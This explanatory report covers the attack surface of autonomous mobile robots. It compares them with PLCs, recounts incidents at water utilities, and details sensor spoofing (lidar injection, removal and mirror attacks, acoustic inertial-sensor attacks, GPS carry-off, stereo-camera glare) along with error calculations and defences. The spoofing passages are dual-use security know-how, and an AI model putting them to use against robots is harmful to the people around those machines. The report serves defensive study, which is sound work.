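# The attack surface of autonomous mobile robots

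## What is an autonomy stack, and what is its attack surface?

An autonomous mobile robot plans its own route through a space, without tracks or floor markings. Warehouses use them to move pallets, hospitals use them to carry medicine and linen, and some towns let small ones deliver parcels along the pavement. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21% more than the year before. Each robot is a set of networked computers with motors attached, so its security depends on who, apart from its owner, can influence what the motors do.

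The older kind of transport robot is the guided vehicle, which follows a fixed path. The earliest, in the 1950s, was a tow truck that followed a wire in the floor; later ones follow magnetic tape or a painted stripe. If a stack of pallets blocks the aisle, a guided vehicle stops and waits until somebody moves it, while an autonomous robot drives round it. R15.08, the American safety standard for industrial mobile robots, makes the same distinction. It covers ground robots that plan their own routes and re-plan when they meet an obstacle, and excludes vehicles that can only follow a predefined path, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. The first part of the standard dates from 2020, and ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists a 2026 reaffirmation with no technical changes.

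The distinction between guided vehicles and autonomous robots is not always clear in practice, since some laser-guided vehicles can travel anywhere they have two or three wall reflectors in view. The difference that matters for security is where the route comes from. A guided vehicle follows a path set on the floor or in a stored program, while an autonomous robot computes its path from incoming data and recomputes it whenever the data change. Anyone who can alter the data therefore has some influence over the robot's path.

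### One delivery, layer by layer

An autonomy stack is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences, divides the stack into perception, navigation and planning, and control. Localization, which is working out where the robot is, deserves its own layer because a robot can detect everything around it correctly and still miscalculate its own position.

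Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a robot to send medicine to a ward. A fleet server, the computer that assigns jobs and routes to a group of robots, sends the robot a destination. The robot runs Nav2, an open-source navigation package that more than 300 companies use, by its developers' count. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes what each part of the software then does.

The stack starts with the sensors. A lidar continuously sweeps the corridor and measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Cameras supply images, and wheel encoders count the wheels' turns. The sensors produce raw data that the stack has yet to interpret, in the form of a list of distances, a grid of pixels and a running count.

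Perception turns the readings into objects. A learned model uses the camera image to detect a person walking towards the robot, and other software marks where the laser met something solid. The results go into a costmap, a flat grid in which each cell is unknown, free, occupied, or free but penalized because it is close to an obstacle. From then on the software works from the grid, so the robot follows the grid even when it doesn't match the corridor.

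Localization combines two estimates of the robot's position. Odometry adds up small movements measured by the wheel encoders and motion sensors. It is smooth, but its errors accumulate, so a second program corrects the drift by comparing lidar readings with a stored map. The robot's position on the map is the odometry estimate with this correction applied, so an error in either one puts the robot in the wrong place on its map, even if the robot has not moved. Everything marked on the map then shifts relative to the real floor, so a keep-out zone around a staircase covers the wrong area.

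The planner searches the grid for a path from the robot to the ward. Staff can mark forbidden areas, speed limits and preferred lanes on the map, and the software reads these annotations from a file and adjusts the costs to match. The controller then takes the planned path and a smaller grid of the immediate surroundings, projects the robot's motion a short way ahead, and chooses speeds that follow the path without hitting anything. As the person approaches, the controller slows the robot and steers it to one side, and the motors receive new wheel speeds. This cycle repeats many times a second until the robot reaches the ward.

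Nav2 also has recovery behaviours. If a perception fault fills the costmap with obstacles that do not exist, one of these behaviours clears the costmap and the robot tries again. This is a sensible response to a fault, but an attacker can refill the costmap after it is cleared.

Middleware carries the messages between all these programs. The most common is ROS, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of open-source libraries and tools that run on top of an ordinary operating system. *DORA* (2026), which proposes a rival design, dates ROS to 2007 and its successor, ROS 2, to 2017. ROS 2 normally sends its messages over DDS, the Data Distribution Service, an open industrial standard for passing data directly between programs without a central server. Each program, or node, publishes its output on a named topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives it. A developer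 can therefore watch any topic without changing the rest of the system, which Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) count as an advantage in *Robot Operating System 2*, but an intruder on an unprotected network can do the same. The original ROS had no built-in security, while ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and access control for designers to configure.

### The safety controller

The safety controller is a separate, certified computer, ideally independent of this chain, that cuts motor power when a person or obstacle is too close. It doesn't need a map, a destination, or the ability to tell a nurse from a laundry cart. If the learned model misses the person in the corridor, the robot should still stop. For any attack, one of the central questions in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large general-purpose models, is whether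 an independent safety mechanism still stands between the corrupted data and the physical action.

The safety controller only keeps the robot from getting too close to people. It won't stop a robot that carries the medicine to the wrong ward at walking pace or streams its camera images to a stranger. An attacker who only wants to stop the deliveries may just trigger the safety controller repeatedly.

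### Measuring an attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of all its entry points, the places where an outsider can put data in, take data out or give commands. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use an entry point to do what the designers meant to prevent. Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known security flaws. On the hospital robot, the service that accepts software updates is an entry point even if its code has no flaws. If the service installs updates without checking who made them, that is a vulnerability.

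A trust boundary is a line in a system where data from a less trusted source should be checked before use. *Case Studies*, by the robot security company Alias Robotics, places these boundaries wherever parties with different privileges interact. One runs between the hospital's network and the robot's own computer. Others may run inside the robot, between the manufacturer's programs and another company's component.

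The idea of measuring the surface comes from ordinary software. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the proposal into a formal measure. They sort what an attacker can use into three sets:

- *M*, the methods: pieces of the program that receive data from outside or send data out, such as the function that accepts a new destination;
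- *C*, the channels: the connections over which outsiders reach the system, such as a network socket;
- *I*, the untrusted data items: stored data that outsiders can also reach, such as a map file that staff can edit over the network.

Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count of these resources "misleading", since it treats them all as equal. They weight each one by its damage potential *d* divided by the effort *e* that an attacker must spend to use it. The measure is then three sums, which they keep apart:

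⟨ Σ *d*(*m*)/*e*(*m*) over *M*, Σ *d*(*c*)/*e*(*c*) over *C*, Σ *d*(*i*)/*e*(*i*) over *I* ⟩

They estimate a method's potential damage from the privileges it runs with, a channel's from what its protocol lets through, and a data item's from its type, since a file can hold executable code and some other kinds of record cannot. They estimate effort from the access rights the attacker must first obtain.

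Two invented entry points illustrate the weighting. A status page that shows the robot's battery level runs with few privileges and requires a staff login, so it gets a damage rating of 1 and an effort rating of 4, for a weight of 0.25. A maintenance service runs with root access (full control of the operating system) and responds to anyone on the network, so it gets a damage rating of 10 and an effort rating of 1, for a weight of 10. A robot with one of each has two entry points and a score of 10.25. A robot with ten status pages and no maintenance service has five times as many entry points but a score of only 2.5. Closing the first robot's status page would halve its number of entry points but lower its score by only about 2%.

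The numbers are a matter of judgement. If the analyst had given the maintenance service a damage of 2, the second robot would have scored slightly worse. Manadhata and colleagues studied how much such choices change their results, and they offer the measure only for comparing similar systems. A system with a high score may still have good code, but any flaws in it are likely to take an attacker less effort to exploit and do the owner more damage.

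Their test cases were two mail servers and two file-transfer servers, and the measure needs adapting for robots. A program's privilege level is a poor guide to the damage it can do when it influences how the robot moves. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them, using an object tracker from another supplier. A malicious tracker could report that the person is very far away, making the robot suddenly accelerate into them. The tracker could do this without root access, by publishing a false position on the topic it normally uses.

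The formal definition is still useful for robots because it includes indirect entry points. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system, and an indirect one if another method passes such data to it. Manadhata and colleagues could not trace most of the indirect entry points automatically, so their scores for the servers are underestimates. Nearly every part of an autonomy stack is an indirect entry point. For example, the program that reads the lidar receives data from the corridor and passes them to perception. From there the data go through the costmap to the planner and the controller.

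### Where the attacker stands

How much effort an entry point demands depends largely on where the attacker has to be.

An attacker on the internet can reach whatever the robot, its fleet server or its owner's cloud account exposes there, and can try the same attack on many robots remotely. An attacker who wants to be within radio range must travel, but can then also reach the robot's wireless links and often its whole local network. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) reports tests from this position on the Reachy Mini, a small social robot whose configuration interface required no authentication. Such attacks work because most home Wi-Fi networks treat every connected device as trusted. They fail where the access point blocks traffic between wireless devices, as it does on most business and guest networks. For a team of robots under wireless control,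 *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) assumes an attacker close enough to delay control messages or overwrite them.

An attacker within range of the robot's sensors can target them with light, sound or a printed pattern, without network access. An attacker who can touch the robot can reach its ports and wiring. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026), a threat analysis of a ground robot that takes its plans from a language model, includes an attacker who fits a device between a sensor and the onboard computer to change the readings. This attack requires sustained physical access but no software privileges. A delivery robot is more exposed to it than a server in a locked room because the robot works among strangers.

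Attackers can also change position. Someone on the internet who takes over a laptop in the hospital is then effectively within radio range of the robot.

### Why a false reading counts as an entry

Sensors fit the definition of an attack surface, as an open maintenance service does, because an attacker can use them to put data into the system. Someone who shines false laser pulses into a lidar does this without breaking into a computer. Moulard and colleagues name sensors among their six kinds of entry point. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that use foundation models, treats false physical signals as a class of attack that corrupts sensing before perception begins. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the robot and another around the server that directs it. They leave the physical environment outside both, so every sensor reading crosses a trust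 boundary.

The usual checks do not work at the sensor, because reflected light cannot carry a signature that proves who sent it, as a network message can. Once the lidar's software has put a false distance into a message, the message itself is genuine, so encryption and authentication in the middleware will protect the false distance all the way to the planner.

A cardboard box in the corridor changes the data and stops the robot, but it is not a cyberattack, because the sensor reading is true and the robot responds as its designers intended. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, which makes the costmap differ from the corridor. A printed pattern that a learned model mistakes for something else falls between these two cases. The camera records the pattern accurately, and the error arises afterwards, in perception. The pattern still belongs on the attack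 surface, because an outsider has chosen the data. It needs a different remedy from spoofing, because a better lidar may reject a false pulse, while a better camera only gives the model a sharper picture of the pattern.

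## What could an attacker reach in a conventional control system, and what does autonomy add?

Much of the world's industrial machinery runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small, rugged computers that each repeat one stored program, often for years. A PLC is a good baseline for judging an autonomous robot because it also turns sensor readings into physical movement, but with far fewer inputs and no planning.

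### A fixed program in a loop

Suppose a PLC keeps a water tank full by controlling a pump. Its inputs are a stop button and a sensor that detects whether the water is above a lower mark and whether it is above an upper mark. The PLC reads and stores these inputs, then runs its program from top to bottom. Under the program, the pump should run if the water is below the lower mark and nobody has pressed stop, and should not run if the water is above the upper mark. The PLC then switches the pump on or off and starts again, usually within milliseconds.

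The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, revision 3, 2023), from the American standards institute NIST, describes the same loop in general terms. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, or set point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor responds. Operators adjust set points from a screen, and engineers change the controller's program from a separate computer.

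An attacker could make the tank overflow or leave it empty by falsifying the sensor reading, changing a set point, replacing the program, or sending the controller a command over its network connection. But the wiring limits the damage, because this PLC can only run a pump.

The inputs are also simple enough to check completely. Three yes-or-no signals have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Two of them put the water both above the upper mark and below the lower one, so the program can treat either as a sensor fault. No engineer could check a lidar this way. Even if a scan had only 500 distances with ten possible values each, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ possible scans, and a false one could look just like a scan of a real corridor.

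### Isolation as the main defence

According to NIST, early control systems had little in common with office computers because they were isolated from other networks, used proprietary protocols and ran on specialized hardware. An outsider usually had to enter the plant to reach one, so controllers had little need to check who sent commands.

Plants that later connected their controllers to other networks tried to keep some of this separation. Engineers often use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's equipment in levels. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by PLCs, operators' screens, the systems that schedule work for the whole site, and the company's office network at the top. Firewalls restrict traffic between levels. NIST recommends a buffer network between the office and the plant so that no message passes directly between them.

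Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, call this the "walled garden" approach. They consider it pragmatic, since securing the controllers themselves may cost too much, but also a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past the perimeter finds defenceless devices.

The perimeter has also become harder to maintain. Companies want production figures in the office and remote access for maintenance, and they build newer control systems from standard computers and network protocols. NIST concludes that these systems are much less isolated than their predecessors. Wireless links reduce that isolation further, because a nearby attacker can use them without touching the equipment.

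### Weak protection behind the perimeter

Industrial robot arms could have little internal protection. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) examined an arm made by ABB, a major robot manufacturer. The arm worked inside a cage and repeated movements that a programmer had stored. It counts as a conventional machine here because it did not plan a route or run a learned model.

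The controller had about half a dozen entry points. An attacker on site could use a USB port, a maintenance socket, the factory network socket, the wiring to the arm's tools or the controller's internal computers. An attacker off site might get in through an optional box that let the manufacturer service the robot remotely, or through the factory network if its owner had exposed it to the internet.

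Protection was poor at nearly all of them. The login system was optional, and it included a passwordless account that owners could not remove. Some passwords were fixed in the software. The controller's internal computers trusted one another and loaded new software without checking a digital signature. Quarta and colleagues took complete control of the controller over the network without a valid login. They altered one setting to move the arm less than 2 mm off a straight line, which can be enough to ruin a workpiece. They also made the operator's handheld screen show the motors as off when they were on.

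A safety board that could stop the arm was much harder to change than the other parts, because it was made mostly of relays and fixed circuits and users could not reprogram it. The false screen was dangerous even if the board still worked, since a person misled by it could walk up to a live robot.

ABB fixed most of the flaws, but it regarded its weak protection of stored passwords as a design choice, on the grounds that the login system was meant more to prevent mistakes than to stop attackers. Although these flaws are specific to one product, the major manufacturers share the same architecture. A follow-up by the same group, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, describes factory devices in general as built on the assumption that components and networks can be trusted.

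Quarta and colleagues also asked 50 robotics specialists how they used and protected their robots. Only 20 replied, so the percentages are rough. Of those, 30% had robots accessible from the internet, 76% had never commissioned a professional security assessment, and more than half did not think a cyberattack was realistic. In two weeks of searching public scan data, the researchers found 28 exposed robots, although they looked for only one type of service from the largest manufacturers.

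Five years later, a much broader study found similar weaknesses in other control equipment. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published *OT:ICEFALL*, a set of 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. CISA (2022), the American cybersecurity agency, issued advisories about them. Forescout has since raised its total to 61 flaws and 13 manufacturers. In most cases, the designers had left out basic protection or implemented it badly, rather than making subtle programming errors.

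For *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) took apart the software of 45 product families, recorded network traffic to learn how each product's protocols worked, and checked whether dangerous operations, such as replacing a controller's program, required proper permission. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability. None of the systems checked a signature on a new control program. For firmware, the permanent software that runs the device, 78% of the devices lacked signatures and only 51% required any login before an update.

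A physical key switch can make up for some of this. NIST advises plants to leave the key in "Run" except when an engineer is changing the program. But Wetzels and colleagues found that only 17% of devices had separate run and program modes, so most owners could not follow this advice. They also found that 74% of the products had a security certificate, so having one was not a reliable sign of security.

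Forescout sells network monitoring for this kind of equipment, and it chose products that were common among its customers, so the percentages may not hold for all control systems. Manufacturers disputed some findings, and more than ten disagreements remained unresolved. Still, a second researcher reviewed every finding, and the team checked its conclusions by experiment or with the manufacturer.

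Reaching this level of access did not take a large organization. Forescout reports that working out a single proprietary protocol took one day to two weeks of one person's time, while the most complex systems took five or six months. Keeping a protocol secret therefore delays a competent attacker only briefly.

The weaknesses have persisted. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes default and shared passwords as pervasive in PLCs and operators' screens. Owners rarely install security updates because doing so would interrupt production, and some controllers stay in use after their makers stop supporting them.

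### Controllers on the open internet

A controller loses its isolation when its owner connects it directly to the internet. In 2025 Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to look for fifteen common control protocols and found 68,243 exposed devices. Some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Shodan does not recognize all of these. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports roughly 134,000 devices, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Bitsight, another company that scans the internet, detected about 170,000 devices a month on average in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). Bitsight had expected its count to reach 200,000, but it did not. The totals depend on how each group scans and what it counts, so they do not show a year-to-year rise.

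SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed American water systems in July 2026. The attackers usually got in through a PLC connected directly to a mobile-network modem. According to CISA, they changed passwords to lock out operators and altered network addresses so that the PLCs lost contact with the rest of the plant. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

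The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) adds reports of flooding and lost water pressure. The consequences depended on what each controller did and whether the utility could switch to manual operation. An attacker could disrupt less through a controller that only monitored equipment than through one that ran a pump.

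EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts 2,203 control-system flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, of which only 29 were used in confirmed attacks. That is a good reason not to treat every published flaw as an emergency. But the count is of little use in judging the risk from controllers that accept commands from anyone, because an attacker can misuse them without exploiting a catalogued flaw. Forescout notes that such weaknesses have not always received CVEs.

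The conventional baseline is therefore a machine with few entry points and weak protection at many of them.

### Six entry points against eighteen

Counting the items an attacker could reach on two imaginary transport vehicles shows what changes when a machine plans its own route. One is a guided vehicle that follows magnetic tape and receives jobs by a simple radio, and the other is an autonomous robot equipped like a well-connected hospital or warehouse model. Real products differ, and another analyst might split or merge some of the items.

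| Source of the entry point | Guided vehicle | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operation and safety | Safety scanner; stop buttons and bumper; operator panel; service port | The same four |
| Sensing | Floor-guide sensor | Navigation lidar; depth camera; inertial sensor; map files |
| Learning | None | Model files; text or speech that a model interprets |
| Networking | Dispatch radio | Wi-Fi; Bluetooth; middleware; web interface; fleet link; cloud account with phone app; update channel; door-and-lift interface |
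| **Total** | **6** | **18** |

The autonomous robot loses the floor-guide sensor and the dispatch radio, keeps four entry points and gains 14. Eight of the additions come from networking, four from sensing and two from learning. Map files are in the sensing group because localization depends on them. Model files contain the parameters a model learned in training, and anyone who can replace these files can change how the robot interprets its camera images.

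An attacker could already misdirect a guided vehicle through its sensor by moving the tape it followed. An autonomous robot has more sensors, and their readings influence more of its decisions.

The four shared entry points can also give an attacker access to more on an autonomous robot. A guided vehicle's panel may offer a short list of stops, while an autonomous robot's panel may accept any point on the map. The service port may lead to a general-purpose computer instead of a PLC. The safety scanner can also be less isolated than it appears. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a MiR-100 transport robot whose safety controller was accessible over the robot's own Wi-Fi.

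Risk depends on how well each entry point is protected and how an attacker can combine them, so tripling the number of entry points does not necessarily triple the risk.

### Connection and autonomy as separate causes

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it sets an old, barely connected guided vehicle against a new, fully connected robot. Newer guided vehicles can also have Wi-Fi, fleet software and remote updates, and hospital models can operate doors and lifts. Conventional robot arms are networked too. Quarta and colleagues cite a car plant where all 259 robots were connected to central control and monitoring systems.

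Changing one feature at a time separates the effects of networking and autonomy. If the guided vehicle gets all eight networking items, with Wi-Fi replacing its dispatch radio, its total rises from 6 entry points to 13, or to 12 if it runs on a single PLC and needs no middleware. If the autonomous robot loses all its networking and staff enter each destination at the panel, its total falls from 18 to 10. In this example, the fully networked guided vehicle has more entry points than the autonomous robot without networking, so networking adds more to the old vehicle than autonomy does.

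The water utilities' PLCs were connected but not autonomous. They had no maps or learned models, but a modem was enough to let attackers in remotely.

Autonomy and networking often come together in practice. Zhu and colleagues argue that newer robots cannot do their jobs without outside connections. Transport robots need a fleet server to assign them work, and service robots receive commands and updates from the cloud. Classical industrial robots needed no such links. On this view, autonomy is partly responsible for the attack surface that networking adds, because a company that buys robots to move goods flexibly around a building also needs a way to coordinate them.

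That argument is convincing for the fleet link but weaker for Bluetooth or a phone app, which a robot does not need to plan a route. Manufacturers add these for convenience, and an owner may be able to switch them off. The sensors are different, because a robot that navigates by lidar has to use whatever light comes back from the corridor.

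## How can false signals enter through the sensors?

A sensor converts physical energy into a voltage and then into a number. A lidar's detector responds to infrared light of the right wavelength whether the light bounced off a wall or came directly from an attacker's laser, and the resulting number contains no record of the light's source.

Sensors also respond to energy they were not designed to measure. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces such responses through nearly every part of a sensor's circuitry. A microphone for audible sound also picks up ultrasound, and it produces a signal when a laser of varying brightness shines on it. *Light Commands* (2020) used the laser effect to send commands to voice assistants. Filters and shielding weaken these responses but rarely eliminate them.

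### Added and missing lidar returns

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse that returns after 67 nanoseconds has travelled 20 m, and the lidar records a surface 10 m away. If a stronger pulse from another laser arrives after 33 nanoseconds, the lidar records a surface at 5 m instead.

An injection attack on a lidar uses laser pulses to add points where there is no surface. With enough pulses, an attacker can create a false wall, and false points close to a robot can make it brake unnecessarily. A removal attack floods the detector with rapid pulses, so that real returns disappear or turn into scattered noise. A lidar treats missing returns as empty space, as Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, so a removal attack can hide a person close to the robot.

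LiDAR spoofing equipment has improved quickly. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) assumed that an attacker could add points only within a strip 8° wide. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best equipment could falsify 99% of the points across 83°, nearly a quarter of a circle.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint, and discard light that does not match. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make spoofing much harder. A lidar can use a fingerprint to confirm that it emitted the light, but not to determine what path the light took on the way back.

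### How false points shift a robot's position

False points can also put a robot in the wrong place on its map, even if they are nowhere near its path. Many lidar localization programs rely on scan matching, which estimates a robot's movement by aligning one scan with another or with a map. The program pairs each point in the new scan with the nearest point in the old one, then looks for the movement that brings the pairs closest together. If *pᵢ* is a new point, *qᵢ* is its partner and *T* is a possible movement (a shift and a rotation), the program minimizes the summed squared distance:

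*E*(*T*) = Σ ‖*T pᵢ* − *qᵢ*‖²

It then pairs the points again and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. Because the distances are squared, a pair 0.5 m apart adds 25 times as much to the sum as a pair 0.1 m apart.

A one-dimensional example shows what false points do to this sum. A robot is standing still, and its lidar sees 100 points on real walls, all with zero offset from the previous scan. An attacker has added 40 false points and moved them 0.5 m between the two scans. For a possible shift *x*, the sum is 100*x*² + 40(*x* − 0.5)². It is smallest where its slope, 200*x* + 80(*x* − 0.5), equals zero, which gives:

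*x* = 40 × 0.5 / 140 = 0.14 m

The program records a movement of 14 cm, the average of all 140 offsets, although the robot has not moved. At ten scans a second, the error could grow by 1.4 m every second as long as the false points kept moving.

A false wall that stays at a fixed distance from the lidar does less harm. If the robot moves 10 cm between scans, the 100 true pairs show a 10 cm movement and the 40 false pairs show none. The estimated movement is (100 × 10 cm) / 140, or about 7 cm, which is about 3 cm too short.

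Scan-matching programs commonly discard any pair whose points are too far apart. A limit of 0.3 m removes all 40 false pairs in the first example, and the estimate returns to zero. But if the attacker moves the false points by only 0.25 m between scans, the false pairs stay within the limit and shift the estimate by 40 × 0.25 / 140, or 0.07 m, which is half the error in the first example.

A much stricter limit would reject correct pairs of points in normal driving, because real points also shift when the robot moves. If the robot turns by 5° between scans, a point 10 m away shifts by almost 0.9 m in the lidar's view. A program can correct for the predicted movement before it pairs the points, but a limit of a few centimetres would still reject some of them whenever the prediction was slightly wrong.

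Real scan matching works in three dimensions, where the shape of the surroundings matters as well as the number of points. In a long, plain corridor, the side walls fix the robot's sideways position precisely, but only a few features, such as door frames and the end wall, show how far along the corridor it is. An attacker who falsifies those features needs far fewer points.

### Tests on moving vehicles

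Nagata and colleagues scored each place on a route for this weakness. The score is high where the points the robot uses to locate itself lie close together, so that one laser can alter most of them. It is low where there are buildings on all sides. In simulation, errors mostly stayed below 1 m at low-scoring places and rose sharply above a certain score. In the band just below that score, however, false walls already put one program, KISS-ICP, 7.7 m off. A false wall caused an average error of 11 m when the researchers chose the laser's position with their method, and 0.7 m when they chose it at random. A robot's owner could use the score to find the stretches of a route that need extra protection.

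The researchers then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors. It carried a Velodyne lidar with 32 laser beams, whose range they limited to 50 m, and they tested three localization programs:

| Program | Error after removal | Error after injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline result, an error of at least 4.2 m for all three programs, applies only to removal. Injection generally did more damage in simulation, but the real equipment could write false points into only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. Even the smallest error, 2.8 m, could place an indoor robot on the wrong side of a corridor wall on its map. The test favoured the attacker because the vehicle located itself by lidar alone, whereas most wheeled robots can also use their wheel encoders.

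Earlier attacks had worked mainly in open areas with few features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended them to built-up and indoor places. Its false wall was flat or L-shaped, so that all its points biased the estimate in the same direction, and it moved between scans by less than the program's distance limit. The paper simulated the attack at 100 points along each of three courses in a public set of campus recordings, and counted a trial as successful if the position error reached 3 m. Averaged over three programs, a stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of trials and a moving one in 87.2%. Combining lidar with inertial readings was not enough to stop the attack, since two of the programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, did this.

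The group also aimed a real laser at a rig resembling a mobile robot, which carried a 16-beam lidar and an inertial sensor through feature-rich indoor spaces. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three programs, a rate calculated by processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values. The programs therefore failed consistently on those recordings, but this is weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks would be. The researchers expect the attack to work less well on lidars with randomized timing or pulse fingerprints.

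A mirror gets past the fingerprint check because the lidar receives its own genuine pulses. In *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a pulse hits a mirror, travels on to a real object and returns the same way. The lidar then records the object as ghost points behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Swinging the mirror moves these points from scan to scan.

The researchers tested the mirror attack outdoors on an electric wheelchair with a Hesai AT128, a car lidar that checks the fingerprints of returning laser pulses. The three programs' position errors were 3.5 m, 4.8 m and 6.0 m. In simulation, the area hidden by the mirror added only a few centimetres of error, and the ghost points caused nearly all the rest. Existing software for removing mirror reflections is generally designed for mirrors that stand still.

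### Checking the lidar against the wheels

False light cannot turn a robot's wheels, so wheel and inertial readings offer an independent check on the lidar. *D-SLAMSpoof* includes a defence based on this, called ISD-SLAM. It calculates the robot's movement once from the lidar and once from inertial and wheel data, and compares the two in direction and speed:

*D* = *w*₁ × (direction error) + *w*₂ × (speed error)

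The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each kind of disagreement counts. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the robot discards its lidar position and continues by dead reckoning, using odometry alone from the last trusted position. When the attack ends, the robot restarts lidar localization and joins the new track to the old one.

On two simulated courses that the researchers had not used for tuning, 96% of the detector's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96), and it missed 3% of what it should have detected (a recall of 0.97). Switching to dead reckoning prevented the sudden growth in position error.

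Those results may not hold in daily use. The researchers tested the defence only in simulation, and they acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test data came from attacks, the published figures would imply false alarms in about 4% of the normal data. At that rate, a robot that nobody attacked would have frequent false alarms. And because odometry drifts, a robot can rely on dead reckoning during a short attack but not for a whole shift.

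### Sound, satellite signals and cameras

An inertial sensor contains a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, but sound at the right pitch can also make it vibrate. *Siren Song* (2025) models the reading as the true acceleration plus a weakened copy of the vibration. The vibration would average out to zero under continuous measurement, but the sensor takes separate samples. If the mass completes exactly one vibration between samples, the sensor always measures it in the same position, and the vibration looks like a steady acceleration. Uncorrected, a false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² would cause a 5 m position error in ten seconds.

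*Siren Song* used sound to attack accelerometers in virtual- and mixed-reality headsets. According to *Light Commands*, earlier researchers used sound to disable drones' inertial sensors. Background noise, the sensor's mounting and the direction of the sound all affect the result, so the attack is less reliable outside a laboratory. Cross-checking sensors helps against this attack too. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the gyroscope that steadies a tracking camera. It notes that the camera's images reveal the attack, because the movement in them no longer matches the gyroscope's readings.

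Outdoor delivery robots may also use satellite positioning such as GPS. Unlike reflected light, satellite signals could carry a signature, but Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, attribute GPS spoofing to the lack of such authentication. In a carry-off attack, a nearby transmitter first matches the real signals, then gradually becomes stronger until the receiver follows it. Xu and colleagues cite a road-vehicle test in which small, continuous shifts in the reported position could lead the vehicle to the wrong destination. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a roadside test of this attack and notes that a standard catalogue of attacks rates it as potentially severe but highly unlikely, because of the skill and equipment it requires. Indoor robots are not exposed to it because they cannot rely on GPS.

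Bright light can make a stereo depth camera detect an object that isn't there. The camera has two lenses and finds the same feature in both images. The closer the feature, the further apart its two positions are. With lenses 5 cm apart and a focal length of 600 pixels, a difference of 10 pixels means a distance of 600 × 0.05 / 10 = 3 m, and a difference of 30 pixels means 1 m. If the light creates spots of glare, the software may mistake two different spots for the same feature and calculate a distance from their positions.

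*DoubleStar* (2021) used projected light to make a flying DJI drone's camera report a false obstacle 1 m away, and the drone braked and hovered. The researchers could shake the drone by moving the false obstacle from left to right. They also deceived a RealSense depth camera, although not on a moving robot.

Ultrasonic sensors, which time sound echoes the way lidar times reflected light, are even easier to deceive. *SoundFence* (2021) found that a second sensor of the same type could make each of three commercial models report a false obstacle. Glare and laser light can also interfere with ordinary cameras. An image can fool a learned model even when the camera works properly, but that is a weakness of the model.

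### Do more sensors protect a robot or expose it?

Each extra sensor is another entry point. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in a *SoK* on road vehicles, argue that combining sensor data (sensor fusion) also gives attackers a new target in the rules for resolving conflicting readings. In their simulation, infrared light aimed at a camera and false lidar points together produced a phantom object that the fusion software accepted.

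One argument for sensor fusion is that an attacker must deceive several sensors at once. If a lidar attack removes a person from the scan, the camera may still detect them. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), which covers cars, ground robots and drones, concludes that fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor.

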